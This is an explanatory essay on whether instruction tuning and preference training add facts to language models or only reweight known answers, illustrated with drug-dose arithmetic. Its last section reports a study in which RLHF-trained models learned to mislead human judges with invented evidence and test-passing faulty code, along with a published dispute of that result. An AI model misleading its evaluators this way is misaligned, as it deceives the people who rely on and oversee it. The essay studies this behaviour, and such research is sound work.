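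The damage also spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. Training on one reasoning task with unknown facts lowered performance on that task by 25.6%. Performance fell by 16.6% on tasks that used similar words to ask for something different, but by only 6.7% on tasks that asked for the same thing in different words. Questions about drug doses tend to look alike, so training a model on doses it doesn't know could especially harm its answers about doses it does know, although none of these studies tested that.

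To explain the loss, Dang and colleagues measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name just before it gave the answer. Attention to the name fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and accuracy fell with it. If the model uses the name less, it must rely more on the rest of the question, which may fit many people. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state reduced the damage.

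This explanation conflicts with what Zucchet and colleagues found. In their models, attention patterns stayed stable while knowledge of the people learned earlier collapsed, and they reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without any attention. They therefore attribute the collapse to changes in the feed-forward layers, which store most associations between names and details. The findings might differ because Zucchet and colleagues trained their models from scratch on biographies alone, whereas Dang and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters and checked their main findings on models of up to 32 billion.

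It matters which explanation is right because overwritten facts have to be taught again, while facts the model has merely stopped recalling may need only a reminder. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then, at the end, on a few known ones as reminders. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% helped much more at the end than when shuffled among the unknown facts. The reminders also helped with kinds of facts they did not include, so most of the old facts must still have been in the model.

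Instruction tuning can therefore teach a model new facts, but the model learns them slowly and becomes somewhat less accurate on facts it already knew. Developers can reduce this loss of accuracy by including familiar facts in the tuning data.

### Two medical models

Google's Med-PaLM is an early example of how much alignment can improve medical answers without making them more accurate. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) started from Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters. They left its parameters unchanged and used a small number of example answers to train a short sequence of numbers, which is added to the model's input before each question. Clinicians then rated the long answers that Med-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and other clinicians gave to questions from the public.

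| Clinicians' judgement of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

By the first two measures, Med-PaLM had caught up with the clinicians. But its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's, and about thirteen times as often as the clinicians'. The small rise over Flan-PaLM may be chance, or it may reflect fuller answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Either way, the training made the answers much more acceptable overall without reducing this kind of error, as one would expect if it mainly taught the model how to present what it already knew. Both models are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

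Meditron is an example of a model with medical training but no instruction tuning. Its developers continued pretraining Llama 2 on medical articles and guidelines. In *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), the versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters outperformed earlier open models on four medical tests, both before and after further training for each test.

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested the smaller version without any such training. She asked the model 200 questions from each of three medical tests, using five wordings for each question, and limited each answer to ten tokens. On PubMedQA, which asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", 99% of the responses contained none of these words. PubMedQA supplies the research abstract that the answer depends on, so this was a failure to reply in the required form, not a gap in medical knowledge.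 With a longer limit, more responses might have included one of the three words.

On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, between 22% and 23% of Meditron's responses were unusable. Its accuracy was 30.0% and 33.5%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.2, an instruction-tuned general model less than half Meditron's size, scored 49.0% and 55.5%. The prompt's wording made a large difference to Meditron, which scored 4% on one of the exams with the standard wording and 30.5% when the prompt gave only the question, the options and a request for a letter.

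Hariprasad concludes that medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions are separate requirements. The wide variation between prompts supports this, but scores so close to guessing can't show how much medicine the 7-billion-parameter model had learned. To find out, one would have to instruction-tune the same model on data with no new medical facts and repeat the exams.

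## Why preference training mostly reweights answers the model can already give

Unlike instruction tuning, preference training usually uses answers that the model itself has written, so a rater can't choose a dose that the model never gives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the aim as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". In one of its examples, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not present it as true in half of its answers about it.

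### The objective and its solution

RLHF adjusts the model to maximise

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model at the start of preference training, usually after instruction tuning, and π is the model developers are adjusting. For a request x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and the average is over the answers π gives. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the same answers, with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ rarely gave.

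The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began and leaves it less room to increase its reward, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the model's answers varied.

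For a single request, calculus gives the best possible π. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, shows that log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] must equal r(x, y)/β plus a constant. It follows that

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal preference training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the result and describes its two extremes. If β is very large, the model hardly changes. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-scoring of the answers that the starting model could produce.

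For two answers a and b to the same request, Z(x) cancels:

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

DPO uses the same cancellation to do without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward through the two models' probabilities, as r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). They put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which a rater prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). What remains is a quantity to minimise for each pair, with w the chosen answer and l the rejected one:

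loss = −log σ(β log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log [π(l)/π₀(l)])

The training step is larger for pairs that the model's implied rewards still rank wrongly. In theory, both methods lead to the same final model.

### Two possible doses

Suppose a model gives only two doses for the dialysis patient, one right and one wrong, and the right dose starts with a total probability of 0.05 across all wordings. The odds against it are 19 to 1, so to make the two doses equally likely, the reward for the right one must be higher by β × log 19, or about 2.9β. If the right dose starts at one in a million, the reward gap must be about 13.8β. A gap of 2.9β would raise the probability only to about one in 53,000.

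These gaps may be easier to reach than they look. If β is 0.1, a gap of 13.8β is a reward difference of 1.38, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that raters choose the right dose 80% of the time. For the dose that starts at a probability of 0.05, 57% would be enough. The penalty alone would not stop a one-in-a-million dose from becoming common if the reward model had learned to score it higher, but getting that dose in front of a rater at all is much harder.

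| | Right dose starts at 0.05 | Right dose starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap needed for even odds | 2.9β | 13.8β |
| Average number of attempts until the right dose appears | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that it appears at least once in 64 attempts | 0.96 | 0.00006 |
| Expected pairs with one right and one wrong dose, out of 100,000 pairs about this patient | 9,500 | 0.2 |

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how good a starting point a model is by the average number of attempts. They point out that if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the basic reinforcement learning update is exactly zero unless at least one attempt in the batch is right. Preference training can still update the model when both doses are wrong, because the rater has to pick one, but the model then learns to favour one wrong dose over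 the other.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a similar limit for simplified language models that learn from checked answers. The number of checked attempts a model needs grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting model's probability of giving the right answer. If the starting model does no better than random guessing on a long answer, that number can grow exponentially with the answer's length.

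Training can even suppress a right answer that the model already gives. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the starting model needed at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. The basic algorithm made that answer extremely rare while the average reward kept rising, and the answer took a very long time to recover. The penalty did not prevent this. Something similar could happen to a rare exact dose if a common, vague answer also scores fairly well and gains probability faster.

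Their remedy is to periodically reset π₀ to the latest version of the model. This also lets the model move far from its original starting point. If each round multiplies the odds of the right dose by 19, five rounds raise its probability from one in a million to more than one in two.

### Counting the bits

A second argument for reweighting is that raters provide little information. A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. A set of 100,000 comparisons therefore carries at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

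A drug formulary, the reference book in which doctors look up doses, contains more information than the comparisons can provide. Suppose it covers 1,500 drugs with 1,000 tokens of text on each. Language models typically need about one bit per token to encode their training text, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The formulary would then hold about 1.5 million bits, or 190 kilobytes, which is fifteen times the limit for the comparisons.

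The doses alone would need much less information. With ten kinds of patient for each drug and sixteen possible values for each dose, there are 15,000 doses of four bits each, or 60,000 bits (7.5 kilobytes). That is below the limit, so the count doesn't rule out teaching every dose with 100,000 comparisons. If a pharmacist always picked the dose closer to the right one, four well-chosen comparisons could identify the right dose among sixteen values.

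Ordinary preference data are much less efficient than this. Most comparisons have nothing to do with doses, and many raters do not know the right one. If a rater picks the right dose 55% of the time, each choice provides only about 0.007 bits of information about which dose is right. At that rate, 100,000 choices would provide about 720 bits, enough to specify 180 doses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows more generally that when a difference is hard to notice, a rater's choices can be as unpredictable as coin tosses and provide almost no information about which answer is better.

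### How small a change can be

Experiments on mathematics show that a model may need to store little to benefit from rewards. Thinking Machines studied LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems and earned a reward for each correct answer. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million added parameters, can hold more than that, and it did as well as training the whole model.

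Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the change much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) to adjust Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Using reinforcement learning with checked answers, they raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, or to 95% when they trained 120 numbers.

Twenty-six bytes could hold only 52 doses of four bits each. Training can't have stored much mathematics in that space, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for example by making the model write longer solutions. Another table in their paper lists a starting score of 88.2% for the same model and test under a different set-up, which suggests that part of the 15-point gain came from how the researchers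 posed the questions or read the answers. Llama models needed larger changes, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

These experiments used checked answers instead of raters' preferences, and Morris and colleagues caution that the result may not extend beyond mathematics. But the experiments show that a large improvement in test scores can require almost no new information. The short programs that measure task complexity led to the same conclusion.

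### Why the count can mislead

Rewards carry few bits, yet they improve strong models quickly. One explanation is that a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. Most of the information in a worked solution concerns its exact wording, and a model in instruction tuning must learn to predict all of it. Morris and colleagues use this difference to explain why instruction tuning raised the score only to 83% with the same 13 numbers.

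The explanation works better for skills than for isolated facts. A model that already knows arithmetic may need only a few bits of information to start checking its work, and that habit helps with problems it has never seen. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on one collection of difficult problems, Qwen's score on a separate set of competition problems rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. Preference training could teach a model to consider kidney function before it recommends any drug. That would improve its answers for doses that follow a general rule, but not for doses that follow no pattern.

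Rewards also vary in how much information they give the model. If the model gives the right dose with probability p, checking one attempt provides an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. That is 0.29 bits when p is 0.05 and about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. A sentence that states the right dose provides −log₂ p bits, which is 4.3 in the first case and 19.9 in the second. In the second case, one sentence therefore provides as much information as nearly a million checked attempts.

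In an online discussion collected in the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), Rishabh Agarwal replied that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million success should change the model much more than one confirming a common success. This is true by the same formula, since the rare success carries all 19.9 bits, but the model needs a million attempts on average to get one.

In the same discussion, Susan Zhang objected that the limit of about one bit per attempt applies only when the model gets a single yes-or-no reward at the end. Thinking Machines also says the limit isn't a fundamental property of reinforcement learning. Rewards for individual steps can provide much more information. If an answer has ten steps with ten options each, a model that guesses at random gets the whole answer right once in ten billion attempts. If a checker marks each step before the model goes on, the model needs about 100 guesses.

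Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in their simplified setting, step-by-step rewards can remove the need for an exponential amount of training. In their experiment, training that rewarded only the final answer made no progress on questions where the right answer started with a probability near zero, but training with step-by-step rewards did. A checker could mark the steps of a dose calculation, but a figure that has to be looked up involves almost no steps to mark.

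### When preference training can add facts

The formula for ideal training rules out only answers that start with a probability of exactly zero, and language models give some probability to almost any text. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask which answers a model can produce with a realistic number of attempts. They call it elicitation when training makes these answers more frequent, and creation when training adds new answers to this set. They argue that the source of the answers matters more than whether the method is instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

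Preference training can bring in new facts if the answers come from outside the model. If a pharmacist writes the chosen answer and the model writes the rejected one, DPO trains directly on the pharmacist's text, including a dose the model might never have given. At one bit per token, a 200-token answer carries about 200 bits instead of one, and 100,000 such answers would carry 2.5 megabytes. An answer from a stronger model could pass on facts in the same way.

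Rafailov and colleagues' method includes a more direct way to teach new answers. Developers who have a set of preference pairs but not the model that produced them first train on the chosen answers by next-token prediction. This is instruction tuning, and it may have the side effects that Gekhman and colleagues found when they trained a model on unknown facts. DPO itself is a less reliable way to teach a dose, because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. Training can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely without making the pharmacist's answer more likely.

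A reward model can also add knowledge of its own. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, so it will seldom contain a dose that the language model hasn't learned. But developers could build it from a larger model, or one with more medical training, and it might then give higher scores to doses that no rater had judged.

Even when the model writes all the answers, it may include the right dose without having known it. A model that guesses evenly among sixteen possible doses gives the right one 6% of the time, and has a 98% chance of giving it at least once in 64 attempts. If a pharmacist with a reference table keeps choosing that dose, training will teach the model a fact it did not know. Under Li and Liu's test, this would count as elicitation because the answer was already within reach, but a short number may be within reach only by guessing. The one-in-a-million case is more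 typical of a model that is confidently wrong than of one that is guessing.

Mathematically, a choice between two of the model's own answers carries at most one bit, and raters can't directly reward a dose they never see. These limits don't prove that preference training can't add knowledge, but they make it very unlikely that general preference training will teach the model a large set of rare doses as a side effect. That would take many thousands of comparisons about those doses, from raters who could look each one up, and it would be simpler to train the model on the reference book.

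## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds facts or improves recall

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of a large model before and after alignment training, using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7%, and the version trained with RLHF averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved by up to 13 points in either direction, but the largest changes came on exams with 60 questions or fewer. On the biggest exam, a set of 1,080 questions that doctors use to assess their own knowledge, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

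In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI found a similar loss on other medical tests, where the base model scored 3–5% higher than the released one. The gap was usually smaller when the prompt included five worked examples. On official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, the base model led by 2 to 6 points without examples and by 0 to 2 points with them. The examples did not contain the answers, so alignment training probably made some knowledge harder to use without erasing it.

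Neither study found that RLHF had added medical knowledge, but multiple-choice exams are a weak test of recall because they list the right answer among the options. RLHF greatly improved scores on TruthfulQA, where many of the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. To do well there, a model mainly has to choose the truth over a familiar saying, and one would expect reweighting to produce that kind of change.

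### Four ways to train on trivia

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested recall itself with closed-book questions that had no answer options. They told three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer with a single name or phrase, without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from four public collections, of which SimpleQA is by far the hardest. The researchers removed every test question they found that asked for the same fact as a training question, so any improvement had to come from facts the model had already stored or from better guessing.

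They compared four methods:

- Instruction tuning trained the model on the correct answers.
- Rejection fine-tuning had the model answer each question five times and trained it on one of its own correct answers, for up to 15 rounds.
- DPO used the correct answer as the chosen one and the model's most frequent wrong answer as the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning with checked answers had the model answer each question five times, while another model marked each attempt right or wrong. Training then made the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

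| Llama-3.1-8B, % correct | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| Instruction tuning | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score by 16 points, while DPO barely changed it. The pattern was the same for the other two models, and on the three easier collections the average gain from reinforcement learning was about 27% of the starting score. A 72-billion-parameter model gained about as much as Llama on Natural Questions, rising from 34.6% to 49.6%. On PopQA, though, instruction tuning came close to reinforcement learning, and the two methods nearly tied for Qwen2.5-7B (22.1% against 22.3%).

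Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the model both making new attempts throughout training and getting feedback on the wrong ones. Their DPO used pairs of answers fixed in advance, so its failure is weak evidence about RLHF, in which the model also makes new attempts during training. But every reward in this experiment depended on a reference answer, so raters who did not know the answers could not have provided the same rewards.

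The judge was also a language model, and the researchers' check of its grading suggests that the gains are somewhat overstated. Human annotators graded 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a gain of 14 points, while the humans accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 earlier answers and 5 later ones. Part of what looked like better recall may therefore have been clearer wording, though samples of 100 are too small to show how much.

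No method made a real difference on SimpleQA, where the three models scored between 3.6% and 5.4% before training. One reason may be that correct attempts were too rare to earn many rewards. But training on the other collections, where rewards were plentiful, did not help on SimpleQA either, although it usually helped on the easier collections. The simplest explanation is that models of this size have not stored most of these facts.

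### Rare answers that became common

Yang and colleagues then let each model answer each question up to 256 times, and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. After reinforcement learning, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 attempts, most of the difference between the results before and after training disappeared. The models could therefore already produce most of the correct answers they gave after training, though only rarely.

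For test questions that a model had got wrong before training, the researchers also counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 random attempts. On Natural Questions, the more often it had appeared, the more likely the model was to answer correctly after reinforcement learning.

| Right answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of failed questions answered correctly afterwards |
|---|---|
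| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

A model can fail a question despite 65 correct attempts because the test scored its default answer, which it produces by choosing the most probable token at each step. The zero row is more surprising because the model had never given those answers and training did not include them. But 128 attempts can easily miss a rare answer, since one with a 1% chance per attempt fails to appear 28% of the time.

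The same arithmetic helps explain which training questions were most useful. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of easy, intermediate and very hard questions (those with no right answer in 128 attempts). The very hard questions made up about 18% of the full training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full data. Training on intermediate questions alone produced 70%, and on easy ones 31%.

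During training, a model attempted each question 40 times, five times on each of eight passes. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts. When it does, it is the only right attempt among five, so training strongly favours it and it becomes more likely on the next pass. The model learns little from easy questions because all five attempts are usually right, and the method uses only differences between attempts. It is less clear what the models learned that carried over to unrelated facts. Part of it may be that they learned to give one specific answer, which would also explain why the later answers were easier for the judge to grade.

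### Training on the facts in the test

Results look different when the training text includes the tested facts, as it seems to have in *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026). Before this training, Qwen3-4B, a small base model, answered 13.1% of PopQA questions correctly. DPO with the correct answer as the chosen response lowered this to 9.7%. Next-word training on the same facts raised it to 30.0%, and combining the two raised it to 37.7%.

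DPO can make the rejected answer less likely without making the right one more likely. Liu and colleagues say this happens when the right answer starts out very unlikely. After DPO alone, the right answer was among the model's 50 most probable answers for only 18% of questions, down from 32%. In the combined method, next-word training supplies the fact while DPO suppresses the popular wrong answers that compete with it. On a second collection, however, DPO alone raised the same model's accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%, so preference pairs that contain the right answers can sometimes teach them.

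### Counting successes in a puzzle world

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a right action can be before rewards stop working. They used a text game so that they could control everything the model had learned beforehand. In the game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams, and in 5% of cases the lock has changed so that only a hammer works. After one failure with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 21%. After two failures, it is 57%, and the hammer becomes the better choice.

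The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games. They varied how often these games showed a player switching after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. Then they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving the room in time.

When the switch had appeared in the games once in 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it had appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer in those runs, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some.

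Because a group of attempts at the same problem teaches the model nothing if all of them fail, the researchers counted the groups in which they expected at least one attempt to switch and win. If q is the chance that a single attempt does so, and each group has N attempts, then

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

A run had about a 10% chance of learning the switch with 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. The total number of attempts predicted success much less well. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when the groups held 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when they held 256. Large groups waste attempts because a second success in the same group adds little.

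The count also accounted for the failures. When the researchers gave four or eight times the budget to models that had seen the switch once in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for a 50% chance of being learned. Splitting one budget into eight fresh starts reduced the success rate from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, because each restart discarded the run's progress towards its first successes.

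An answer that reinforcement learning seems unable to teach may be learnable with more attempts. Anyone who reports that a model could not learn an answer should also report how many attempts it made, how they were grouped and how likely the answer was at the start of training.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do not expect the figure of 35 to hold outside this game. Their models had at most 85 million parameters, and switching tools is a single rule that works for every obstacle, so a success with one chest helped with all the others. In one run, a model learned to switch tools for an obstacle on which it had never tried the alternative during reinforcement learning. Learning one isolated fact does not help with others in this way. In Yang and colleagues' SimpleQA runs, the models could already answer about 5% of 2,000 training questions and saw each question eight times. That probably gave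 them several hundred groups of attempts that included a correct one, and they still did not improve.

### Answers that a model stores but never gives

Even a thousand attempts may not reveal a stored answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer was not among them, the researchers added it. They then measured a model's knowledge by how well it could rank the candidates:

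K = pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Answers can be ranked using the model's outputs, either by the probability the model gives each answer or by how likely it is to call each one true when asked. They can also be ranked using the model's internal state. To do this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on other questions to predict from that state whether an answer is right. The classifier's K was on average 40% higher than the best K from the model's outputs, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

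One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". When each of the two right answers was paired with each of the four wrong ones, the right answer had the higher probability in only three of the eight pairs. The classifier ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones.

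In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, because a random ranking will sometimes put the right answer first when there are few wrong ones. Using the classifier to choose among the model's own answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Preference training on a model's own answers can't directly reward knowledge that never appears in those answers.

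Written reasoning brings out some answers that a model otherwise almost never gives. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found this even for simple questions that don't require multiple steps. The model writes down related facts that help it recall the one it needs. But if it invents one of these related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Reasoning helps much less when a fact is missing. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered only 5–15% of the facts that the reasoning-trained models did not seem to have stored, compared with 40–65% of those they had stored but failed to recall.

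Reinforcement learning can also improve this kind of reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason about mathematics and programming do not automatically reason well when recalling facts, but that rewarding correct answers can teach them to. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), instruction-tuned models did worse than reasoning models until they were prompted to work through the hierarchy of categories around a fact. Reinforcement learning then improved recall of facts outside the training questions. These were frequent facts that the models had previously failed to give, so the result may not extend to rare ones.

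Evidence from inside the models is broadly consistent with this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with the same models after further training and found that factual knowledge was stored in the same places. The internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones was also very similar, but the pattern behind refusals had changed. The trained models had adapted old representations of knowledge and developed some new ones. A new representation does not necessarily hold a new fact, but it remains possible that training added some facts.

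### From trivia to drug doses

Most of the questions that reinforcement learning helped with are probably easier than questions about dialysis doses, because more documents cover their subjects. SimpleQA may be a closer comparison, and none of the methods tried worked on it. Similar training might improve a small model's answers about common drugs but do little for rare ones. Larger models could gain more, since they have stored more of the facts they fail to recall. Results from medical reinforcement learning are hard to interpret on this point, because the training usually rewards answers that need both reasoning and recall.

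Repeated sampling is also much less informative for doses, because a model that guesses among sixteen plausible values will almost certainly give the right one within 128 attempts. A correct attempt at a person's name is much better evidence of knowledge, because there are thousands of possible answers. One way to test whether the model knows a drug's dose is to ask about similar drugs that need a different dose. If the model gives the same dose just as often for those, its correct answer for the original drug is probably a coincidence.

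Proving that a model lacks a fact is even harder, because failing to elicit the fact may only mean that researchers used the wrong method. If an answer does not appear in 1,000 independent attempts, its probability in any one attempt is very likely below 0.3%, but it could still appear once in a million attempts. Better prompts, written reasoning, internal classifiers and training on other facts can each uncover some hidden knowledge but may miss the rest.

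The training text provides stronger evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly what their models' training text contained because they had invented the people it described. If the training text is open, researchers can search it for a particular dose, as Jia and colleagues did for abbreviations, although a search may miss unusual wording. Researchers can use neither approach with most commercial models. If a model cannot reliably give the right dose with a clear prompt and time to reason, hospital staff can give it the reference table without having to determine whether the dose is missing or merely hard to recall.

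## What human raters and automatic graders can judge in a specialist field

In the trivia experiments, every reward depended on a list of correct answers. Ordinary preference training has no such list, so the reward depends on what raters notice in the few minutes they spend on each pair of answers.

Suppose raters compare two answers about the dialysis patient. One confidently states a wrong dose, and the other gives the right dose but advises the doctor to check it. If raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the wrong one 98% of the time afterward, and a model that gave the right one 90% of the time would give the wrong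 one 87% of the time.

The same arithmetic favours the right answer if raters prefer it 60% of the time, so even mediocre raters can help. Problems arise when most raters can't tell which dose is correct and choose by tone instead.

### How tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a response's tone affects raters' judgements of its accuracy. They had five models do tasks such as answering how-to questions and summarising news articles, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

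| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, even though these contained the most. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but workers earned only £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for several kinds of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes per pair. Other workers gave each answer an overall score, which factual errors lowered much less than refusals to answer.

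### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged work the models had produced before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 people saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

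| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers people accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but they invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the students' tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

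Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning, which was too little to answer about 86–88% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues gave both the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Training on general chatbot preferences then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance.

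They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the corrected training might still make wrong answers more persuasive. Their comparison is still directly relevant to specialist knowledge, because a reward model that scores an argument without the passage is much like a rater who judges a dose without a reference table. Both can reward only what sounds right. When both the judge and the model had the passage, similar training improved accuracy a great deal.

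### What reward models learn about doubt

A reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics and general knowledge, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer began with the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

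*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores.

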